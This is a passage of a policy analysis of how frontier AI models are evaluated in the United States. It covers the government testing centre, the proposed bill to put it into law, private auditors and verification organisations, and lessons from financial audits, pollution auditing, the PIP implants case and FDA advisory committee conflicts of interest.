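Others told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, particularly for a small office without a permanent head. The centre also cannot act on a warning about a dangerous model itself, so the warning is more useful if it quickly reaches someone who can.

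These benefits don't require the White House to control what the centre concludes or publishes. The centre's staff could brief Kratsios and Cairncross on the day they finish a test, then publish the results without the dangerous details on a fixed schedule. The president's advisers would get the information early but could not quietly suppress an unwelcome result. The reports so far don't show whether the new arrangement includes any such protection.

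The NSA, like CAISSI, is subject to political pressure. Three days after signing the executive order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to agency staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA may therefore want to use the models it is judging, which could tempt it to play down their dangers, or to exaggerate them if it wanted to keep a powerful model from others. This is a reason to have a second assessor, even though the NSA has no commercial stake.

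### The bill to put the centre into law

Congress could make the centre more secure by creating it in statute, because an administration can otherwise rename or reorganise it without Congress's approval. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would do this. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in June with co-sponsors from both parties.

The House Science Committee (2026) considered text that would give the commerce secretary 60 days to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. A president would find it harder to move a centre required by law out of NIST than one created by an administration. But the secretary would act through the under secretary for standards, and both are political appointees. A legal duty to publish findings, with exceptions for secrets, would protect the results more directly than keeping the centre in NIST.

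The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's current funding, but Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending bills. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Because the centre was meant to do more of its own testing, that limit could matter as much as the budget.

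Obernolte has also put the centre into a broader draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that this draft would let federal law override state AI laws for three years. Combining the two could win the centre more support from industry but lose the votes of members who want to protect state laws.

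The separate bill has made no recorded progress since the committee approved it in June, according to *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

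## The case for accredited private evaluators

Even Obernolte's bill would leave the government's testing centre with a small budget and a cap on technical experts. Supporters of private testing expect any agency to face similar limits, so they want government to do less of the testing itself. The government would set the result developers must achieve, such as a model that gives no serious help to someone making a pathogen, and several licensed private organisations would check whether developers achieve it.

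Private firms can pay more than the civil service, and five firms hiring at once can grow faster than one office that depends on Congress for money. Some already sell AI checks. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new service from the American accountants' professional body and a company called AIUC. The service combines a standard review of a firm's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Desai's own firm, Schellman, also sells AI assessments.

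Competition is supposed to make the testers better as well as more numerous. The *Congressional Briefing* from Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification, describes a marketplace that "rewards rigor and continuous improvements". Whether the market rewards rigour depends on who chooses the tester. An insurer probably wants a rigorous test, but a developer with a launch date may prefer a quick and easy one.

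Private auditors also keep any single institution from controlling AI oversight, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A White House that wanted to hide an unwelcome finding would have a harder time with five private firms than with one small office in the Commerce Department, though it could still pressure whoever licenses the firms.

### Frontier AI auditing

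Brundage and colleagues have worked out the most detailed design for private auditing. It covers "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. An auditor would use non-public information to check a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with the relevant standards. The government would set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent or misleading work.

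The auditor would examine the whole company, because even a sound test of one model can give a false picture of the danger. A developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while its staff use an internal model with much wider permissions. The developer may give the chatbot a new tool a week after the audit. Thieves may also copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded server and run them without the safeguards that the auditor checked.

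Not every audit would go equally deep. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, which tell readers how much confidence to place in the conclusion:

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an online interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
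| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of computing, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

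At level 1, the auditor mostly relies on what the company tells it. It might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyber attack. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests (a back-check) and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers are using. It could also report whether the company followed its own rules when it released the model.

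Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They count the evaluation group METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year if people invested in it, and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027. Auditors therefore had no ready way to catch a developer determined to deceive them, which is when the public would most need an auditor.

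Developers can afford audits more easily than the government can. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. Ten such audits would use up the American testing centre's current budget.

The auditor would also have to meet independence rules. The lead auditor could hold no shares directly in the company, and people would have to wait before moving between audit firms and developers. An audit firm should not depend heavily on one client. Other professions often cap one client's share of a firm's fees at 10% or 15%, but Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher cap because there are so few frontier developers. A higher cap is realistic, though it weakens the rule in the market where a client would be hardest to replace. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to fund the audit.

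Many of the co-authors work for organisations that could do these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded to promote such audits, raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. These interests don't make the design wrong, but someone with less to gain should check the estimates of cost and readiness.

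### Independent verification organisations

Fathom's design puts more weight on testing the product. An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) would use its own tools to check whether a model meets a safety outcome set by the government. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares this to crash-testing a car rather than auditing the manufacturer's paperwork. A developer that joined would get a mark that customers trust and what Fathom calls "legal clarity", which could include a stronger defence if someone sued over harm.

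Fathom, the leading promoter of this market, would make verification compulsory for catastrophic dangers, including cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. For ordinary injury and property damage it prefers a voluntary system, and it accepts that a competitive marketplace suits this part better. Fathom would therefore rely least on competition for the greatest dangers, and Stein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they reserved the most critical audits for public bodies or their appointees.

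The original version of a Virginia bill would have let these organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), but legislators cut it back to a study. The final text, in Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether a framework for verifiers is feasible and what effect it would have. The relevant standards concern personal injury and property damage.

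According to BillTrack50, the commission must consider how to measure AI's risks, which standards already exist, what other states do and what a scheme would cost. If it favours going ahead, it must also assess whether licensing is practical. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) shows that the state set aside $25,000 for the work. That is enough to review existing research but not to try out tests.

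Connecticut will test the idea in a pilot. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations to take part, and a research institute will evaluate the results and make recommendations (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) lists the measure as part of Public Act 26-100. Participation is voluntary for companies.

The pilot could show whether verifiers can do the work at a price that companies will pay. It will show less about whether they are strict, since companies that expect to fail are unlikely to volunteer. The state could learn more by giving the same product to two of the verifiers without telling either about the other. If they disagreed, the evaluators could look into whether one was lenient or had used a weaker test.

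### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditor

In both designs the developer could still choose who examines it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to prevent this. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to jobs. Developers would still pay, but an auditor could not win more work from them by being lenient.

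This goes further than a code of ethics because it removes part of the temptation. The next section covers experiments on whether such changes affect what auditors report. The common fund should also help new firms enter the market, because they could get work without knowing anyone at a developer.

The plan's main weakness is that the fee is opt-in. Careless developers, which most need an audit, might stay out while cautious ones join, and the public would then know less about the careless ones. Congress could fix this by making the fee compulsory for developers above a certain size. Government agencies and large customers could also refuse to buy models from developers that have not joined.

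The Federation of American Scientists argues that private auditors are needed partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence and expertise of federal agencies. The same argument counts against the clearinghouse, which would also be a federal body. Officials who wanted a lenient audit could choose a firm likely to provide one. Choosing at random among the firms qualified for each kind of test would make this harder.

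### Laboratories that test electrical equipment

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has recognised private testing laboratories since 1988. Its rules let employers use certain equipment, most of it electrical, only if one of these laboratories has certified it. The best known is UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories. The manufacturer chooses the laboratory and pays for the test.

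A laboratory must be independent of the companies that make, sell or use the products it tests. It must also inspect factories after certification to check that their products still match the one it tested. OSHA oversees the laboratories and leaves the evaluation of products to them. It examines a laboratory's staff, equipment and procedures before recognising it, and audits it afterwards. Recognition lasts five years before the laboratory must renew it, but OSHA can withdraw it sooner.

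Brundage and colleagues cite UL as evidence that companies will pay for certification voluntarily if people avoid products without it. OSHA's rules add a legal reason to certify, because employers can break the law by buying uncertified equipment. AI developers face no such rule in most of the United States.

This arrangement is easier to run for electrical equipment than it would be for AI. Laboratories test a product against a detailed published standard, so two competent ones should agree on whether a heater overheats, which makes leniency easier to catch. For frontier AI, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, there are not yet agreed auditing criteria that are detailed enough. AI systems also change much more often than heaters. The nearest equivalent to the factory inspections would be the continuous monitoring that Brundage and colleagues propose, with a certificate that lapses automatically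 when the developer makes an important change to the system.

### Financial audit after Enron

American law has required public companies to hire outside auditors since the 1930s, and the accounting profession long supervised itself. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Arthur Andersen collapsed too, but only after investors had lost their money.

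Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The board is a non-profit corporation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, approves its rules and budget. According to NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a Commerce Department report on AI, the board registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work, and can investigate and punish them. People who sent comments to the NTIA suggested a similar board for AI that would train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest.

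The board inspects audit firms with at least 100 public clients every year and others at least once every three years. Inspectors pick a sample of audits, 64 at each of the biggest firms in the latest round, and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. A serious deficiency means the auditor had not gathered enough evidence, although the client's accounts may still have been correct. The firm gets a draft of the report and has 30 days to challenge it. Once the board approves the final version, the firm can also ask the SEC to review the findings before the report becomes public.

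CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) examines the recent results for Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers. In the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 26% of the audits sampled at these four firms had serious deficiencies. The figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%.

If the earlier trend had continued, the four firms would have reached between 14% and 17% in 2025. According to the analysis, the odds that chance explains the latest drop are 1 in 14,000. A change in which audits the inspectors picked or how strictly they judged them could still explain it. The board published a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement but offered no similar explanation for this one.

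The SEC under President Trump had also replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. All four firms' reports carried the same date in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ran from May 21 to July 22, which could mean that some firms had persuaded the board to remove findings. The author admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process confidential. The firms may really have improved a good deal, but the public can no longer be sure how much.

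An AI version of the board would face the same danger, since politicians would appoint its members or approve its budget. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving several governments the power to appoint and remove members, and funding the board from several sources. That would make it harder for one administration to weaken the board, though the board would probably take longer to set up.

Still, only the inspections revealed that, two decades after Enron, a quarter of the sampled audits were deficient, even though all four firms were registered, experienced and subject to detailed independence rules. If AI auditors were accredited but not inspected, nobody would know how often their audits were deficient.

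### Tests that miss the danger

Critics accept that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest but doubt that a market of verifiers would examine the right things. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important sources of risk and the harms that affect people most. The group cites the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

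Supporters have a partial answer. Fathom wants the government to set a required outcome instead of a checklist, so a verifier could not pass a dangerous model just because the developer had completed the paperwork. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and widen an audit if they notice something worrying. The public summary would state the audit's scope, so customers would not mistake a test for one danger for approval of the whole system.

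But verifiers need a way to test whether a model meets the outcome a law sets. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. If a law says only that a model must give no serious help with a biological weapon, each verifier has to decide what counts as serious and how hard to try to get such help from the model. The verifiers would then set much of the standard themselves. A government that licensed them would need enough experts of its own to compare their methods, ideally on the same model, so private testing reduces the need for public staff but doesn't remove it.

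### Legal protection in exchange for a certificate

The Center for Democracy and Technology also fears schemes that protect AI companies more than people. If a certificate shields a developer from lawsuits, the developer has a reason to find the cheapest verifier that can issue one. People harmed by the product could lose their best chance of compensation, and the developer would have less reason to fix dangers the verifier missed.

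There is a reasonable case for giving a certificate some legal weight. Courts have little to rely on when they judge whether an AI company took proper care, and an honest outside review is useful evidence. Giving certificates legal weight also encourages developers to join a voluntary scheme. But a court can treat a certificate as evidence without granting the developer immunity. Lawmakers could also deny any benefit to a developer that withheld information from the verifier or changed the model afterwards.

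Auditors want protection too. Brundage and colleagues worry that a small audit firm could face a ruinous lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after a critical report, and might therefore refuse to examine the riskiest systems. They propose a limited legal shield for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They add that lawmakers must avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is responsible for harm.

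### Competition in leniency

Verifiers that compete for developers' business could win it by being easy to satisfy. A strict verifier takes longer, costs more and sometimes delays a launch. If customers can't tell its certificate from a lenient rival's, the strict verifier loses work and has to relax its methods or leave the market. Only a few groups can test frontier models well, so losing even one this way would matter.

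Some auditors share this worry. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the September accord between the White House and AI companies, argues that rules protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Desai makes the related complaint that the accord calls for independent assessments but does not define independence, specify who is qualified, or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different degrees of rigour. The point about undercutting is sound, even though both commentators work in an industry that would gain from accreditation rules, which would also keep out cheaper competitors.

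Some supporters of private audits argue that concern for reputation will keep auditors honest. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen's collapse as evidence that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. That risk should deter a firm from approving accounts it knows to be false, but it is a weaker check on ordinary leniency, which may never come to light. A verifier could pass a dangerous model for years before anyone misused it, and even then people might blame the criminal or the developer instead.

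The better reply is to change how the market works. The clearinghouse would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and an inspection board could repeat some audits and withdraw accreditation from firms whose work proved unreliable. Standard contracts would give every auditor the same minimum access and the same right to report unfavorable findings. Firms could still compete on skill under these protections, but adding more firms without them would mainly give developers more chances to find a lenient one.

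### What American law now requires

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports that the audit requirement covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, including OpenAI and Anthropic. These developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028.

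The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer is meeting its duties under the law, which include publishing and updating a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. Unlike an IVO, the auditor does not test the model, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak plan. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). For a company above the revenue threshold, the first penalty could cost about as much as a level 2 audit.

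California has started by regulating the auditors. The Transparency Coalition reports on two new measures there: SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering AI audits. Registration makes auditors easier to find and hold responsible, but it proves little about their skill until the standards exist.

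Congress has not yet required any outside assessment. Obernolte and Trahan's broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a section on independent verification. According to Fathom, the Commerce Department's testing centre would license IVOs to watch frontier models for catastrophic risks. An IVO that found a serious problem would notify the US attorney general and those of participating states, who could ask a court to stop the developer or impose penalties. Because the draft would override state AI laws, it might replace the Illinois audit with a federal system that had no licensed verifiers yet.

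Developers disagree about how much force a bad evaluation result should have. Fathom reports that Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous. OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role and let developers hire their own auditors. The VET AI Act, a separate and more modest Senate bill, defines "external artificial intelligence assurance" as an independent and impartial evaluation of an AI system, according to the text on congress.wiki. The September accord promises outside auditors without defining the term, and the bill would at least supply a definition.

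## Whether findings change with who pays and chooses the evaluator

Supporters of a clearinghouse for AI audits expect auditors to report more honestly when the company they examine neither picks nor pays them. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on this with AI evaluators. The best evidence from any industry is an experiment economists ran on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

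### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, the factory hired and paid the auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution board.

Audit teams needed specified degrees and a new certificate every two years, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

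Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change the system for about half of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose the 233 treatment plants at random, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The treatment covered the audit years 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

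- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of honest work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

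The researchers measured accuracy with the score

Δ = (Δ_water + Δ_air) / 2

where each term is the average gap between the auditor's readings and the back-checks, in standard deviations. A score of zero means a perfect match, and a negative score means that the auditor reported too little pollution. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

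Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some of the control plants, whose auditors had no warning that this could happen. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), with most of the readings just below it. In the back-checks, 59% of these plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings at control plants falsely showed compliance. The treatment cut that share by around 80%, to roughly 5%.

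Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit at treatment plants than at control plants. Because the same firms reported differently under different rules, the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some misreporting continued in the treatment group, where particulate readings just below the limit were still much more common in audits than in back-checks.

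The treatment plants also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the control group about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have cut their emissions most, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The average effect depends partly on a few very dirty control plants. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the high readings were real.

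Factories had reason to care about honest reports because the board punished serious violations. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the factories. American AI developers face no such penalty from the Commerce Department's testing centre, so more honest reports might change their behaviour less.

### Which part of the treatment worked

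Duflo and colleagues cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the back-checks, because they introduced all four together. The sample was too small to test each one alone. The back-checks may have caused most of the effect, and the source of the money may have mattered little.

The evidence on pay for accuracy is slightly better, since it started a year later. Reported pollution at the treatment plants fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but there was no group of treatment plants without it for comparison. Back-checks may also have worked by themselves, since auditors who had recently had a control plant checked began to report more accurately at control plants.

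The researchers think that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who was randomly assigned but paid too little would still skip the measurements. An auditor who faced back-checks but needed the factory's business would still gain from a reputation for leniency. This is plausible, and a reason to be careful about copying only the cheapest part.

Gujarat kept the main changes. 3ie (2019), which funds studies of development programmes, reports that the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a factory.

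Pollution readings are easier to back-check than AI test results. Two competent laboratories should get similar readings from the same chimney, but AI results also depend on the test settings. Paying AI evaluators to match a back-check could discourage the most useful kind of report, in which one team finds a dangerous ability that everyone else has missed. It would be safer to pay for accuracy only on tests with fixed settings.

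### The PIP breast implants

Around 2000, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants worldwide, began filling some of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical gel. To sell implants in the EU, PIP needed approval from a notified body, and it had a contract with TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company.

EU law required TÜV to review PIP's quality system and design file and to check that the factory kept following the system. TÜV carried out eight assessments between 1998 and 2008 and approved PIP each time, according to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*. PIP knew about every visit in advance. TÜV never physically inspected an implant or audited the company's business records.

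French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women already had PIP implants. PIP went bankrupt and its managers went to prison, so some of the women sued TÜV instead.

German courts at first sided with TÜV. One appeal court held that TÜV owed the women no duty of care, because its assessment was meant to let the manufacturer sell its products. But in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice found that the rules also protected patients. It said a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or read business records, but had to act with due diligence when it had evidence that a device might break the rules.

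The French case took a decade. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts that a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that judgment, and France's highest court sent the dispute to another appeal court in 2018. The highest court ruled again in May 2023, and Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that this decision finally confirmed TÜV's liability.

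That ruling, by the Cour de cassation (2023), describes warning signs that the auditors could have seen in PIP's paperwork. The company's recorded purchases of approved gel were too small for the number of implants it made, and in 2004 it bought none. The Paris court had held that TÜV did not have to make surprise visits until September 2006. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory, because the earlier purchase figures already justified a surprise visit. It also found that auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary had played down the problems they noticed, recommended keeping the certificate, and become increasingly close to the manufacturer.

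Critics fear this kind of closeness when a company keeps paying the same tester. But the ruling's summary doesn't say that TÜV approved the implants to keep a customer, and the weak inspection rules explain much of why it missed the fraud. A public inspector who announced every visit and never opened a box could also have missed it.

The case is therefore better evidence for checking the product than for changing who pays. An AI evaluator faces a similar problem if the developer supplies a special copy of a model for testing. The evaluator could also sign up as an ordinary customer, without telling the developer, and run some of the same tests on the public version.

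### Drug advisers with ties to companies

Members of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) advisory committees aren't employed by the drug company whose product they discuss, but some consult for it or own its shares. The agency makes the decision, but their votes influence it. The FDA's action matched 262 of 298 committee recommendations from 2010 to 2021, according to a review cited in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025).

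FDA advisory committee members must disclose their financial interests, and those of their spouses and dependent children, before a meeting. If FDA staff find a financial conflict, they can exclude the member, which is called *recusal*, or grant a waiver, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. To grant a waiver, the FDA must find that the interest is too small to matter or that the committee's need for the member outweighs the conflict. It must also publish the interest and its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting.

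Conflicts of interest are much more common in some fields than in others. At 17 recent meetings on opioids and related drugs, there were 15 recusals and one waiver among 496 invitations. Over a similar period, the cancer drugs committee had 57 recusals and 24 waivers among 673 invitations. AI testing is probably more like cancer research, because many of the people who understand the newest products have worked with the companies that make them.

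Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members from 1997 to 2011. It compared members who had no financial ties with those tied only to the company seeking approval and those tied to both that company and its competitors.

| Member's ties | Odds of a vote for the sponsor, compared with no ties | If an untied member had a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor |
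|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 times, which could easily be chance | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 times | 83% |

The last column converts the odds into probabilities for an evenly balanced vote. It suggests a seat on a company's advisory board matters far more than an average tie. Members who had received speaking or similar fees from both sides were somewhat less likely to support the sponsor than members without ties, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014).

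Ties to competitors may not cancel out the bias from ties to the sponsor. For members with ties to both sides, the plausible range calculated from the published p-value is about 0.8 to 1.7, which includes the 1.49 for members tied only to the sponsor.

The study shows that exclusive ties and favourable votes are correlated, but not how much of the difference in votes the money caused, because the ties were not assigned at random. A company may invite experts onto its board because they already like its approach, and those experts might have voted for its drug without being paid.

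However, a 2009 study found no significant link between members' ties and their votes, and *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reported on research arguing that conflicts had little practical effect on voting outcomes. These findings are compatible with Pham-Kanter's result, because only about 13% of the people at the typical meeting had a conflict. On a committee of 12, that is one or two members, and raising their chance of voting yes from 50% to 60% would add less than a fifth of a vote on average. An AI evaluation may have only one or two lead evaluators, too few to outvote a biased one.

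Indirect ties are easier to miss. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 FDA committee meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in a group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether these representatives voted differently.

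### How AI evaluators get money and access

Most AI evaluators have some connection with developers. METR has relied mainly on donations and has not charged developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. SecureBio and FAR.AI have government contracts, and AVERI has raised some of its money from employees of AI companies. Taxpayers fund UK AISI, but developers are among the backers of its alignment grants.

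A developer's money can affect trust in a test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch made the funding public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding. People who had treated the benchmark as independent had to reconsider how much to trust it, although none of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or that the score was false.

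Free access and credits can influence an evaluator as much as cash. An evaluator that reports on new models needs to see them early, and a developer can usually withdraw that access without giving a reason. So a non-profit that refuses all fees may still hesitate to publish a harsh report. Access guaranteed by law or a long contract would reduce this pressure more than banning credits, which mainly help small groups afford long tests.

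*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that current funding is fragile because many evaluators are small and donations are unpredictable. It also warns about evaluators who hold shares in a developer, depend on its repeat contracts, or later take a job there. These problems matter more as outside evaluation grows, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators.

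People move between these organisations. Elizabeth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded the group that became METR. That group began inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had also worked at OpenAI. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Brundage went from OpenAI to AVERI and the EU's scientific panel, and UK AISI recruited staff from Google DeepMind.

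All of these moves went from a developer to an evaluator or a government. They bring knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, but former employees may keep shares in the developer or friendships there. Moves in the other direction are more worrying, because an evaluator who hopes for a much better paid job at a developer has a reason to please it now. There seems to be no public count of moves either way, and no study of whether they affect what evaluators report.

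### When leniency pays

A simple calculation shows how back-checks and assignment might change an evaluator's incentives. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that a testing firm would earn $600,000 in profit if a developer renewed its contract. After an honest but harsh report, the chance of renewal is 50%. After a lenient one it is 90%. If the firm cared only about money, it would be lenient when

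g × V > p × C

where g is the increase in the chance of renewal, V is the profit from the renewed contract, p is the chance of being caught, and C is the cost of being caught. Leniency here is worth 0.4 × $600,000, or $240,000. If losing its accreditation and its other clients would cost the firm $2.5 million, the results are as follows:

| Invented case | Expected gain from leniency | Chance of being caught | Expected cost | Net gain from leniency |
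|---|---|---|---|---|
| No back-checks | $240,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $190,000 |
| Back-checks on 20% of reports that detect 60% of lenient ones | $240,000 | 14% | $350,000 | –$110,000 |
| Back-checks on 20% of reports that detect 30% of lenient ones | $240,000 | 8% | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| No back-checks, but a third party assigns all future work | $0 | 2% | $50,000 | –$50,000 |

Back-checks deter leniency in this example only if they are good at detecting it. That could be a problem for AI, because a firm can often blame a low danger score on its choice of settings. Even if back-checks detected leniency every time, it would still be profitable if the only penalty were redoing the work at a cost of $200,000.

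Assigning evaluators to developers removes the reward for leniency, so even a small chance of being caught is enough to deter it, provided the body that assigns the work doesn't quietly act on developers' complaints about strict evaluators. An evaluation firm might still want other things from the developer, such as early access or jobs for its staff.

Many real evaluators would report honestly even if it lost them money. Some may also be biased without knowing it. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client's interests. But the firms that worked under both systems in Gujarat changed their reports when the incentives changed, so incentives are worth fixing even if they are not the whole problem.

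### Pooled funding and assignment

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose and pay the evaluators. Even the smallest contribution could buy several of the $1 million audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, so a lack of money need not prevent independent evaluation.

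A common fund stops one developer from punishing an evaluator by withholding its fee. But all developers would still have an interest in easy tests, and large contributors to a voluntary fund could threaten to leave. The Health Effects Institute had better protection because half of its core funding came from the government. A compulsory levy or a similar share of government money would make an AI fund much safer from pressure by developers.

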